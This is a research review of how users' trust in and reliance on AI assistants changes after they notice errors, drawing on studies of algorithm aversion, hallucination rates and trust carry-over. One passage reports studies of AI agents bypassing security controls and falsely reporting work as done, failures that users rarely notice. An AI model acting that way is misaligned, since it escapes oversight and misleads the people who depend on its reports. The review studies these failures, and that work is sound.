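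Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool. They earned $0.50 if they obtained the intended diagram. For each diagram the software drew a random price, and participants paid that price and used the tool only if they had bid at least as much, so their best strategy was to bid exactly what the chance was worth to them. Average bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The errors therefore reduced reliance, as algorithm aversion predicts. However, bids did not differ significantly between errors on easy diagrams ($0.23) and errors on hard ones ($0.25; p = .161), and the difference did not grow when the tool made several errors.

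The bids also show how heavily participants weighed the errors. Someone who cared only about average winnings, and expected the tool to keep up its record, would bid $0.45 after one error in ten, $0.35 after three and $0.25 after five. That is a drop of 20 cents from one error to five, but actual bids dropped by only 6 cents. By this rough measure, each additional error lowered bids by about 30% as much as it should have for such a person. Yet people who had seen a tool succeed nine times out of ten bid as if it had barely an even chance of succeeding. They may have doubted their ability to write a good prompt, or thought the effort not worth a few cents. Either reason would lower bids at every error rate and could also explain why more errors made so little difference.

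### Why the results differ

The maths and diagram experiments may conflict less than they seem. In the maths experiment, an easy failure lowered expectations of ChatGPT's success by about 5 percentage points more than a hard one. With a $0.50 prize, a 5-point drop in the chance of winning is worth 2.5 cents. In the diagram experiment, Anthis and colleagues found a gap in bids of about 1 cent, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the true gap could be 2 or 3 cents. Their result is good evidence against a large effect of easy errors on bids, but the maths experiment did not find a large effect of failures either.

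The effect was larger in the parenting experiment, which varied how strangely the chatbot failed, whereas Anthis and colleagues varied which diagrams the tool failed on. People may hardly distinguish a botched diagram of three boxes from one of seven, and both are very different from an answer about baby food. Failures on easy tasks often look strange, but the strangeness, rather than the ease, may account for most of the drop in reliance.

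Anthis and colleagues suggest that reliance also depends on how clearly people can see the pattern in a tool's errors. They distinguish alignment, where the tool's strengths and weaknesses match what users expected, from clarity, where users feel sure what those strengths and weaknesses are. A calculator is nothing like a person, yet people rely on it readily because they know exactly what it can do. In the diagram experiment, the tasks ran from simple to complex or the reverse, so all the errors came at one end. Participants could easily see that the tool failed on simple diagrams, even if this surprised them. Errors on easy and hard diagrams had similar effects, as expected if clarity is what matters.

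Chat users rarely get such a clear demonstration. They see errors one at a time, weeks apart and on unrelated subjects, and miss many of them. Even if people can accept odd errors once they understand the pattern, they may never discover a pattern through ordinary use. Anthis and colleagues propose an experiment in which the errors are random or depend on something obscure, such as unusual characters in a label. They expect a hidden pattern to reduce reliance more than an unexpected one.

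The choice of measure also matters. Anthis and colleagues asked participants before and after the experiment how far they agreed with statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity". These ratings differed significantly between easy and hard errors (p = .036, in a test for a difference in only one direction), so opinions may react to the kind of error when bids do not. This cannot be the whole explanation, because parents in the Dewey experiment also changed their behaviour, at least in choosing a link. But both links were free and participants could take only one, so even a slight loss of confidence could tip the choice, as it could in the all-or-nothing bets of 2015.

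Finally, people who know more about AI may find its failures less surprising. In the public registration of the parenting experiment, *Human assessment of chatbot misunderstandings*, Raux (2024) predicted weaker effects among people very familiar with AI. Anthis and colleagues found a similar pattern when exploring their data. Participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones, while the others did not. After five easy errors, they also bid 9 cents less than participants who followed AI more closely. Anthis and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and it involves only part of the sample, so it needs repeating.

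Users' own accounts support this. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said their experiences with hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor loss and 31% a significant one. Some of those reporting a significant loss had not known about hallucinations before and apparently lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example. If surprise is the cause, strange errors should reduce trust in assistants less as more people learn to expect them.

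### Severity and timing

An error's consequences should also affect reliance, whether the error is strange or ordinary. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people an AI that sorted 14 images. Participants played either a military operator looking for security risks or a moderator protecting children on social media. In most groups the AI made one mistake, labelling something harmless as dangerous. The groups differed in whether the mistake was severe or minor, as other people had judged beforehand, and whether it came first, last or at a random point.

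Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5. The average was 3.03 in the groups assigned to severe errors and 3.27 in those assigned to minor ones. One participant said, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Average trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last. When a minor error came last, the average was 3.35, so the last position did not by itself reduce trust much.

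These results are less general than they look. Differences between individual groups were significant only in the military setting, where a severe final error lowered trust by about 0.85 points compared with no error. Each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people. When Freel and colleagues left out the groups that saw no error, the combined effect of severity and timing was no longer significant (p = .08). They also measured trust rather than reliance, and the classifier produced labels instead of conversation.

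The error weight introduced earlier concerns only how often the system is wrong, but a user deciding whether to rely on an assistant should also consider how much damage its errors can do. An invented drug dose matters more than ten misspelt names. Giving the invented dose ten times the weight of a misspelling would make an estimate of accuracy worse, but it might help the user decide whether to ask the assistant about drugs again.

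It is harder to justify reacting differently to an error because of its timing, since early and late errors are equally informative if the system has not changed in between. An early error does give the user time to see the system recover, and some moderators in Freel and colleagues' study said that their opinion improved in this way. Dreyfuss and Raux always put Dewey's two failures at the end, just before they asked parents to choose a link. The timing was the same for both groups, so it does not explain the difference between them, but it may have made both kinds of failure look worse than they would in the middle of a long period of use.

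### Common errors and harmful errors

Two recent studies suggest that the visibility of errors keeps users' reliance from following an assistant's real performance. Reliance would roughly follow performance if users reacted most strongly to the errors that were most common or did the most damage.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared common errors with noticeable ones. Each of their 800 participants read an AI's moral judgment of a situation shown in a picture and a short text, along with the AI's step-by-step reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step or added a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error and then rated from 1 to 7 whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

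| Reasoning | Share who reported an error | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Step missing | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Missing steps were by far the hardest flaw to spot and reduced trust the least. They were also the most common flaw in the unaltered reasoning that Park and colleagues examined from six models, appearing in roughly 56–68% of it, well ahead of contradictions and inventions. A contradiction or an invented detail is visible in the text, but readers can only notice an omission if they know what should have been there. Some omissions were probably harmless, since writers often skip steps that readers can supply for themselves.

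Participants who saw flawed reasoning and reported an error gave an average trust rating of 1.99, compared with 3.12 for those who reported none, which was close to the rating for sound reasoning. Flawed reasoning therefore seems to reduce trust mainly when people notice the flaw. But this comparison may exaggerate the effect of noticing, because people who disagreed with the judgment or distrusted the system from the start had more reason to look for faults.

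*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) found that experienced users expected more serious failures to be harder to notice. The study looked at AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user instead of only answering questions. The researchers used Reddit posts to list 23 ways in which agents fail to do a job as the user expected. Then 73 experienced users read descriptions of some of these failures and rated how serious each was and how easy it would be to notice. Across the 23 types, the two ratings had a rank correlation of −0.61, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. The serious failures that people expected to miss included getting round a security control and falsely reporting work as done.

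When Mittal and colleagues asked the same users to recall a failure they had experienced, nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology. Yet 13 of the 16 people who later read a description of this failure said they had experienced it. A failure can evidently be common and visible without being memorable. By contrast, only 5 of 17 people said that one of their agents had bypassed a security control, and some of the other 12 may not have known that theirs had.

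Serious failures put people off when they know about them. Participants were less willing to delegate again after an agent bypassed a security control than after the other failures, with an average rating of 2.14 out of 5. So users do not seem to weigh harm wrongly once they see it. But harmful failures often stay hidden, while an irrelevant answer about baby food is obvious. The participants were frequent users of agents rating written scenarios, and bypassing a security control has no exact counterpart in a chat about pensions. Still, a chat assistant can also fail without the user noticing, for example by leaving out an exception to a pension rule that applies to that user. An update that removed the absurd answers but not such omissions could therefore lead users to rely on an assistant more without making it much safer to rely on.

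## Whether an error in one topic changes reliance in others

If algorithm aversion spreads from one topic to others, a user who catches an assistant leaving out an exception to a pension rule will also doubt what it says about recipes, software and medicine. Whether that would be a mistake depends on how the assistant's errors are distributed, and recent tests show a very uneven distribution.

### How unevenly errors fall

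*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 language models programming requests involving pieces of code that do not exist. A good answer would have pointed this out. The table shows how often the models instead wrote as if the code were real.

| Nonexistent code in the request | All 17 models | Largest models |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript packages | 94% | 87% |
| Rust packages | 87% | 84% |
| C header files | 76% | 68% |
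| Go modules | 63% | 50% |
| Python packages | 63% | 50% |
| Java interfaces | 33% | 15% |

The percentages are rough because only twelve of the requests concerned JavaScript packages. Even so, someone who had tried such requests only in Java would be badly prepared for JavaScript.

Academic references show a similar spread. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that models fabricated 26.6% of references in research on AI and language processing, about 40% in biomedicine and climate science, and 50.1% in structural engineering. The paper's explanation is that AI researchers publish much of their work freely online, where it ends up in training data, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals. *HalluHard* also suggests that models hallucinate less on well-documented subjects. It cites a hallucination rate of around 1% for GPT-5 models on an older test about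 well-covered topics. On its own questions, which lean towards niche information, Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of about 30% with web search and 60% without. The two tests are graded differently, so the exact ratio means little, but grading alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

An assistant's accuracy also depends on the language of the conversation. In *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), a test of AI agents, Claude Opus 4.7's success rate on the first attempt was 14 percentage points lower in ten other languages than in English. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) scored Gemini 3 Flash at 91.0 for translation through widely used languages and 75.4 through African and South American languages with little training data. The next-best model scored only 43.7 on the second group. These weaknesses can be hard to discover. In *XLGoBench* (2026), models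 scored nearly 100% in every language on easy tasks, and gaps opened only at intermediate difficulty, with the largest in Tamil and Telugu. A Tamil speaker who tested an assistant with a few simple questions would therefore not see the weakness.

Users also can't assume that chat assistants are weakest on specialised or high-stakes subjects. In *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 produced no hallucinations or critical mistakes on questions about stroke care. By contrast, *Beyond Fluency* (2026) counted between 103 (GPT-5.6) and 132 (Claude Opus 5) errors per model in answers to 31 prompts about Saudi dialect and culture. Only 11% of these errors were hallucinations. The most common kind was ambiguous framing, which an outsider would probably miss.

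Knowing which model is best overall doesn't tell users which is best in a particular field either. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 factual questions in six broad fields, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%. At the test's launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that no model led in every field. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in law, for example, and Grok 4 in health.

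A user's knowledge of where an assistant is weak may go out of date. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* found that all five models invented packages more often in Python than in JavaScript (4.38% against 2.04% for Claude Haiku 4.5), whereas a 2024 study had found the reverse. But in *Refusing the Impossible*, where the request itself mentioned a nonexistent package, models did much worse in JavaScript than in Python. Which language produces more errors therefore seems to depend on the kind of request as well as the year.

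### Why one level of trust cannot fit

Suppose an assistant answers 98% of cookery questions and 70% of tax questions correctly, and a user asks 100 of each. Its overall accuracy is 84%. A user who expects that accuracy on both topics trusts the assistant 14 points too little on cookery and 14 points too much on tax.

Whether this does harm depends on the user's alternative. Suppose it is a website that is right 80% of the time on both subjects.

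| Source used | Right on cookery | Right on tax | Total out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant for both | 98 | 70 | 168 |
| Website for both | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Assistant for cookery, website for tax | 98 | 80 | 178 |

A user who trusts the assistant equally on both subjects will never choose the best plan, which is to use the website for tax and the assistant for cookery. With trust at 84%, they use the assistant for both. If a few tax errors push their trust below 80%, they switch to the website for both, which gains 10 correct answers on tax but loses 18 on cookery. Some of Dreyfuss and Raux's participants made this kind of all-or-nothing choice.

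Judging each topic separately would help only if the user noticed errors equally well in both. Suppose the assistant gives 100 answers on each topic, with 2 errors in cookery and 30 in tax. The user notices both cookery errors, because the dishes fail, but only 3 of the tax errors. If they count each noticed error once, they will estimate the assistant's accuracy at 98% on cookery and 97% on tax.

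### One assistant, three tasks

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction*, tested whether people carry their opinion of an AI system from one task to the next. Their 240 American participants worked with a simulated assistant on three tasks in random order: finding grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

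Each task had ten rounds, for 7,200 rounds in all. In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and the assistant's answer, even when they had answered themselves, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the assistant was to be right next time. They also gave this rating before the first round of each task.

Participants who finished one task with a rating 10 points higher began the next with a rating 3 to 4 points higher, depending on the statistical method. Biswas and colleagues conclude that people carry an overall impression of an assistant from one task to the next.

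The correlation alone is weak evidence for this, because people who are optimistic about AI would give higher ratings throughout, whatever they had just seen. An analysis in the appendix compares each participant only with themselves, and it found that a rating 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a rating only 0.4 points higher at the start of the next, which could easily be chance (p = .414). But this analysis probably understates the effect. Each person changed task only twice, and someone who happened to start the second task with a high rating would also tend to finish it with one, which distorts the comparison.

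The assistant's actual accuracy gives a better test, since the researchers randomised the order of the tasks. Each extra point of accuracy in the previous task raised the next starting rating by 0.088 points. Someone who had just seen the assistant get 90% of picture questions right would therefore start about 5 points higher than someone who had just seen it get 30% of grammar questions right. This suggests that experience carries over, but only a little. Higher ratings also made participants more likely to let the assistant answer, but by the study's estimates, a 5-point difference would change the share of rounds they handed over by only about 2 percentage points.

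Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as a departure from rational belief, because the tasks were unrelated. That standard seems too strict. Participants knew they were dealing with one assistant, and a system that does badly at one task may well have faults that affect others. In this experiment, accuracy on one task was unrelated to accuracy on others, but participants could not have known that.

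### Learning at half speed

The same experiment measured how quickly people changed their minds within a task. The researchers compared participants with the Beta-Binomial model, a standard account of how an ideal learner estimates a success rate. The model represents a starting belief as counts of imaginary past successes and failures, then adds each real result to the matching count.

Take someone who thinks an assistant has a 70% chance of being right, and holds this belief about as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers. They start with 7 imaginary successes and 3 imaginary failures. After one real answer, their belief should be

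- after an error: 7 ÷ 11 = 63.6%
- after a correct answer: 8 ÷ 11 = 72.7%

A person with a firmer belief should change it less after an error. With 70 imaginary successes and 30 failures, one error would lower the belief only from 70% to 69.3%. To find out how firm participants' beliefs were, Biswas and colleagues asked them at the start of each task what they would think if the next answer were right and what they would think if it were wrong.

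Participants' ratings moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the model prescribed (52% in the main analysis). The person in the example would fall to about 67% after the error instead of 64%. The model's measure of how firmly participants held their beliefs came from their own answers, so they moved less than those answers implied they would.

Slow updating is the opposite of the overreaction that algorithm aversion implies, in which one error would push the belief well below 63.6%. In this example, someone who moves half as far is counting the error as about half an error. If people also count each success as half a success, their estimates will still approach the truth, but they will need more answers.

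However, this result is weaker evidence against the theory of algorithm aversion than it looks. The 52% is an average over errors and correct answers, so it could hide a stronger response to errors. It may also be too low, because many participants gave inconsistent answers to the hypothetical questions. For this reason, the main analysis kept only 3,430 changes in belief, and any remaining noise would make people look less responsive than they were. Looser rules for excluding answers gave similar results, between 47% and 49%.

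### From one answer to another

Ten rounds on a single task give people a fairly clear picture of an assistant, but chat users more often see one good or bad answer and then ask about something else. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied what people infer from a single answer. Their "human generalization function" describes what a person believes about a model's chance of answering one question correctly after seeing how it did on another.

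Online participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw the model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 sets used to test language models, on subjects including law, medicine and logic puzzles.

Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change people's estimates, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would, and showed participants more of those. The 18,972 examples they collected this way therefore contain many more changes than a random sample would.

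According to the trained model, changes in people's expectations depend on how closely the topics are related and how difficult the questions are. People who see an error in chemistry are likely to revise their expectations about a question on metabolism, but a correct answer about a television sitcom does not change their expectations about arithmetic. A correct answer to a basic question about colours would barely affect expectations for a hard chemistry question, but an error on the basic question probably would. This effect of difficulty resembles the human projection that Dreyfuss and Raux describe. In a small additional study, Vafa and colleagues found that people were better at predicting other people's answers than a language model's.

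Errors changed people's minds more often than correct answers did. For random pairs, the trained model predicted a 46% chance of a change after an error and a 32% chance after a correct answer. Both figures are probably too high, because the model was trained on a collection with many changes. The difference is not necessarily an overreaction, because an ideal learner who expects success also moves more after an error. In the Beta-Binomial example, the learner moved 6.4 points after an error and 2.7 after a correct answer.

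### Why a more capable model can do worse

Inferences like these can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that are both perfect at arithmetic. One can do nothing else, while the other can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn earlier. A user who sees the second model solve the advanced problems may reasonably conclude that it can do all three.

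Suppose there are 100 problems of each kind. The user gives the weaker model only the arithmetic, and it gets all 100 right. They give the stronger model everything, and it gets 200 right and 100 wrong. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the user is better off with the weaker model.

Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models that are now outdated, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and several versions of Llama 2. They scored how well people's predicted beliefs matched each model's answers, and varied how much a misplaced belief in a wrong answer counted. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest (0.569, against 0.528 for GPT-3.5). When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, as they might for someone who would use a model only if 99% sure of it, GPT-4 scored lowest (0.379) and the much smaller Alpaca scored highest (0.392).

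The differences in the high-stakes case are small, and they come from BERT's predictions of what people would believe, not from people choosing when to use a model. The ranking is also not evidence about how current models compare. But the mechanism can apply to strong models too, because it requires only that a model's successes lead people to expect other successes that do not follow. Error rates in 2026 are uneven enough that this could easily happen.

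### Errors in one's own field

If people rarely apply what they learn from an assistant's errors to unrelated subjects, they may trust it too much, rather than too little as algorithm aversion predicts. They would notice its errors in their own field but keep trusting it on other subjects, as in Crichton's Gell-Mann amnesia. Nielsen quotes Wikipedia's definition of this as a cognitive bias, a label that makes it sound better established than it is. Essays and blog posts have applied the idea to chatbots, but no experiment appears to have tested that directly.

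Researchers could test this directly by recruiting specialists, showing half of them an assistant's errors in their own field and the other half its correct answers, then measuring how often each group checked or followed its answers in an unrelated field. The groups should differ little if Gell-Mann amnesia occurs, and a lot if the errors cause a general loss of trust. The researchers would also need to know how accurate the assistant was in the second field, because unchanged trust is a mistake only if the assistant is unreliable there too.

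The results of Biswas and colleagues and Vafa and colleagues tend to support amnesia, or at least count against a collapse of trust. But neither study selected experts who caught the errors through their own knowledge, as Evans did with the smartphone figures. An error that people find themselves may feel more significant than one pointed out by an on-screen notice.

"Amnesia" may also be the wrong word, because users could remember an error and still consider it weak evidence about the assistant's accuracy on other subjects. They would sometimes be right, since experts tend to ask harder and more obscure questions in their own field. For example, a structural engineer might ask for specialist references, which models often invent. If the engineer then asks how long to boil an egg, the invented references are a poor reason to distrust the answer. Pension law is more worrying, because the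 assistant may get obscure details wrong and the engineer may not know enough to notice.

### From one algorithm to another

The best evidence that distrust spreads comes from research on government algorithms. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants. In a typical study, people read about an algorithm in Arkansas that had wrongly cut a disabled woman's hours of care. They then rated from 1 to 7 how likely an algorithm in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations. Other participants read the same story about a person in Arkansas and rated a person in Kentucky. The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. People who worked or had trained in technology gave similar results in a case about benefit fraud.

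Longoni and colleagues call this algorithmic transference and attribute it to people's belief that algorithms are similar to one another. In one study, participants rated how similar algorithms doing such work are to one another at 5.60 out of 7, and how similar people doing it are at 4.46. Knowing more about AI did not reduce the effect. But the difference between algorithm and person almost disappeared (4.64 against 4.45) when participants read that different contractors had trained the states' algorithms and that the algorithms had little in common. It also disappeared when a human would make the final decision.

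The main studies compared a failed algorithm with a failed person and had no group that read about no failure. Part of the gap could come from people already believing that algorithms make more mistakes in this kind of work. The effect of describing the algorithms as dissimilar makes this less likely but does not rule it out. The gap was also modest, usually half a point to one point on the seven-point scale.

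These results concern spread between two separate algorithms doing the same job, whereas the spread that matters to Evans is between different jobs done by one chat assistant. If spread depends on perceived similarity, it could be weaker in Evans's case because pension law and smartphone sales look very different, or stronger because the answers come from the same assistant under the same name.

Distrust may sometimes spread to other topics and other systems. Biswas and colleagues describe an experiment by Richardson and colleagues in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use other, unrelated ones. They also cite Manoli and colleagues, who found that harmful behaviour by one AI system lowered people's moral opinion of AI systems in general. Harmful behaviour may reduce trust more widely than an ordinary factual mistake because people see it as a sign of character.

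### What makes a loss of trust spread

The findings conflict less once we ask what each group of participants could reasonably think had caused the error. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose Evans expects an assistant to be wrong on 5% of pension questions, or on 25% if it habitually misreads its sources. After finding the wrong smartphone figure, he puts the chance of such a habit at 30%. He should then expect an error rate of

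0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 5% = 11%.

If he were 90% sure of the habit, the figure would be 23%. So the same mistake can justify a mild or drastic loss of trust on another topic, depending on how sure he is of the habit.

Most users cannot diagnose the cause of an error, so they judge by appearances. An error suggests a cause that would also affect the next question if the two questions seem related, if the first seemed very easy, or if the two systems involved are described as similar. When an error seems confined to one kind of question, people can limit their distrust to that kind, as participants did in an experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues. Appearances are often misleading, though. Python and JavaScript seem similar, yet models' error rates in the two differ widely, and a tendency to misread sources could affect subjects that have nothing else in common.

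Experience in the new topic can correct a mistaken first impression. In the Beta-Binomial example, where the starting belief counts as much as ten answers, ten more answers would halve any initial difference between two people's beliefs. People who learn at half speed would need about twenty. But this works only if they find out which answers were right, and they may never find out on a subject like pension law.

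Users are also more likely to bring a good impression to a new topic than a bad one, because they use assistants for many things that current models do well. Confidence can carry over between topics as easily as distrust, so for most chat users the greater risk may be that an assistant's success with everyday questions makes them trust it too much on subjects where they cannot check its answers.

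## What users do after a noticed error, and for how long

In the 2015 experiments, participants who had lost confidence in the model could respond only by betting on a human forecaster. Chat users have many more options, most of which don't involve giving up the assistant, so a study that looks only for people who leave will miss much of how errors change users' behavior.

### Six ways to respond

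Suppose someone asks an assistant how much they can pay into a pension and notices that it has used last year's limit. The table shows what they might do next and how each reaction would probably change how many messages they send that assistant.

| Response | Example | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct it | Supply the right limit and ask for a new calculation | More |
| Ask again | Reword the question or open a new chat | More |
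| Check elsewhere | Keep asking, but look up each figure on an official website | About the same |
| Restrict it | Use it for emails and recipes but not for pensions | Slightly fewer |
| Switch product | Put the same questions to a competing assistant | None |
| Carry on | Fix this one figure and change nothing else | About the same |

The number of messages a user sends is a poor measure of reliance. A user who starts looking up every figure relies on the assistant much less but may write to it just as often, while one who moves to a competing product may rely on AI as much as ever. If the assistant really is worse at pensions than at emails, a user who recalibrates would restrict it to tasks like emails. An experiment with a single task cannot detect this change.

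### Being able to change a forecast

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether people would use an imperfect model more readily if they could alter its forecasts. Participants forecast either high school students' scores on a maths test or the airline rankings of US states. They learned the model's average error (17.5 percentiles for the test scores), then chose between using the model and using only their own forecasts. For some, choosing the model meant using its 20 forecasts unchanged, while others could overrule ten of them or adjust all of them by a limited amount. The table gives the share who chose the model.

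| Study | Forecasts | No changes allowed | Some changes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test scores | 32% | 73% and 76% |
| 2 | Airline passengers | 47% | 75% and 77% |
| 3 | Test scores | 47% | 68% to 71% |

The size of the permitted change hardly affected how many participants chose the model. In Study 3, 71% chose it when they could move its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71% when the limit was 5, and 68% when it was 2. The model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average, and a change of 2 can correct very little of that, so participants can't have been counting on fixing its mistakes. On average, they used only part of the allowance, moving the forecasts by 1.3 percentiles when the limit was 2 and by 5 when it was 10.

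Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people dislike being unable to step in when they suspect an algorithm is wrong, and that a little control removes much of this dislike. The all-or-nothing choice may also have contributed, since a small concession could have persuaded people who were nearly undecided.

In these three studies, participants learned the model's average error but did not see its mistakes before they chose. Study 4 is closer to what happens when someone has just seen a system fail. Its 818 participants first made ten forecasts. The researchers assigned each of them to use the model's forecasts unchanged, adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, or adjust them freely. Participants then learned their own average error. Satisfaction and confidence fell significantly only among those who had used the model unchanged, although their forecasts had been, if anything, slightly better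 than the others'.

All participants then chose a method for ten more forecasts. Among those who had been able to adjust the model, 30% chose to use it without adjustments, compared with 12% of those who had used it unchanged. Having some control had apparently made people more tolerant of the model's errors, even when they chose to give up that control.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with 280 people who forecast hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time of day. The model's forecasts were off by about 80 bicycles on average. When participants had to use its forecasts unchanged, 51.1% chose the model, compared with 73.9% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 50 bicycles.

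Bohlen and colleagues also showed some participants charts of how each factor, such as temperature, affected the model's forecasts. Of these, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who saw no charts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Participants saw the charts only once, before they started, so the result doesn't show whether explaining each answer would help. But it suggests that people care more about being able to change a result than about knowing how the model produced it.

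### Correcting a chatbot

Users of chat assistants can change an answer however they like, keep half of it or throw it all away. If control makes people tolerant of errors, chat users should be more forgiving than the 2015 participants. This seems likely for tasks such as drafting an email, where users can see what is wrong and fix it by hand.

Telling the chatbot to fix its own mistake is less like adjusting a forecast, because the user doesn't control the new answer. For *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025), Zhan, Xu and colleagues interviewed 12 people about false or misleading answers from ChatGPT. Some had only told it that it was wrong, while others had supplied examples, error messages or more detailed requirements. Five saw no improvement, and four got better answers, all after giving explicit instructions. One participant found that with each addition the result "just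 got more murky". The interviews took place in early 2024, and current assistants probably handle corrections better. When a correction fails, however, the user has noticed a second error.

Correcting an answer also takes knowledge. Anyone can move a forecast up or down, even if this doesn't improve it, but a user can't ask for a missing exception to a pension rule without suspecting that there is one. Users therefore have the least control over answers on subjects they know nothing about, where they most need it. Where they do have control, the extra tolerance could be harmful. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants benefited from staying with the model because it forecast better than they did, but the same tolerance towards an assistant that is bad at tax law would be overreliance.

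Chatbots usually apologise when a user points out a mistake. In *Who's Sorry Now*, 162 people read conversations in which a fictional user, Alice, caught an error and the chatbot apologised and corrected it. The apology was a bare "I'm sorry", an explanation of the error, or an expression of concern about the trouble it had caused. Participants generally preferred the explanation, but they preferred the expression of concern when the error was a biased suggestion, and had no clear preference when the chatbot had invented a reference.

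The content of the explanations may be part of the reason. When Alice questioned a booking time, the chatbot said it had overlooked a time zone difference. When she questioned the reference, it said it generates answers from patterns in its training data without checking them. That could make any of its answers wrong, whereas an overlooked time zone affects only one booking. Participants were less willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the invented reference than after the wrong time (p = .0016).

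Participants did not react very strongly to any of the errors. When asked whether they would be angry and would stop using a chatbot that made such a mistake, they gave average ratings between 3.3 and 3.7 on a seven-point scale, indicating slight disagreement. But the chatbot fixed every error, Alice was always satisfied, and nobody had to decide whether to use the chatbot again. The study therefore shows which apologies people like, but not whether an apology keeps them using the chatbot.

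### Sixty questions and five confident mistakes

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, followed people's reactions over a longer series of answers. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI system's answer and a percentage for the system's confidence. The researchers made up the questions so that nobody could know or look up the answers. Participants judged whether each answer was correct, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned whether they were right.

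In the control group, the system was right about 70% of the time, and its confidence scores were informative throughout, ranging from 45% to 85% when it was right and from 20% to 55% when it was wrong. A second group saw answers and scores of the same quality on 45 questions, but on questions 11 to 15 the system was wrong every time, with scores between 70% and 100%.

The control group bet 7 cents on average and judged 89% of answers correctly. The group that saw the confident mistakes bet 5 cents and judged 78% correctly. Bets fell by 1.4 cents in an analysis that compared people's bets before and after the mistakes. Seeing five correct answers with low confidence scores had a smaller negative effect.

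In another experiment, the researchers varied the number of confident mistakes. The table shows average bets in cents soon after the mistakes and over the last 20 questions.

| Confident mistakes | Up to question 40 | After question 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| 7 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 9 | 5.6 | 5.8 |

A single mistake had no statistically significant effect. After three or more, people's bets fell and then barely recovered. Their judgment of when to believe the system recovered better. Those who had seen nine mistakes judged 72% of answers correctly in the earlier period and 84% in the later one, but they were still reluctant to bet on the system.

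This caution cost participants money. They stood to gain or lose the same amount on each bet, so someone who cared only about average winnings would have bet the full 10 cents whenever they thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. Even the control group bet less than that. In the main experiment, after the point where one group had seen the mistakes, that group earned about 4.0 cents per question, while the control group earned about 5.2.

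The result supports the prediction that a loss of reliance lasts, but the experiment tested this only over a short time. It took 6.7 minutes on average, so the 45 answers after the mistakes took about five minutes. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that people often use real systems in bursts, and that longer gaps might weaken strong feelings of trust or mistrust. The bets also measured how far participants trusted their own reading of the confidence scores, which most chat assistants don't display. The nearest equivalent may be an assistant whose confident tone has just proved to be an unreliable sign of accuracy.

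Another version of the experiment mixed trivia with maths and put the confident mistakes in only one of the two. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected type and by 0.53 cents on the other, so more than half of the drop carried over. The carry-over was stronger than in the experiment with grammar, travel and picture questions, perhaps because the mistakes came in a burst and with high confidence. The researchers labelled each question as trivia or maths. Chat users get no such labels, so they may find it harder to tell which of their questions are of the same type.

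### Why people who leave stay wrong

In Dhuliawala and colleagues' experiment, participants saw whether each answer was right, even when they had bet little on it. Their distrust faded slowly, but they kept getting evidence that could correct it, which someone who stops using a chat assistant does not get.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this problem the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one. People who overrate something keep using it and discover their mistake, while those who underrate it stop using it and never find out. Opinions across a population can therefore end up too low even if nobody overreacts.

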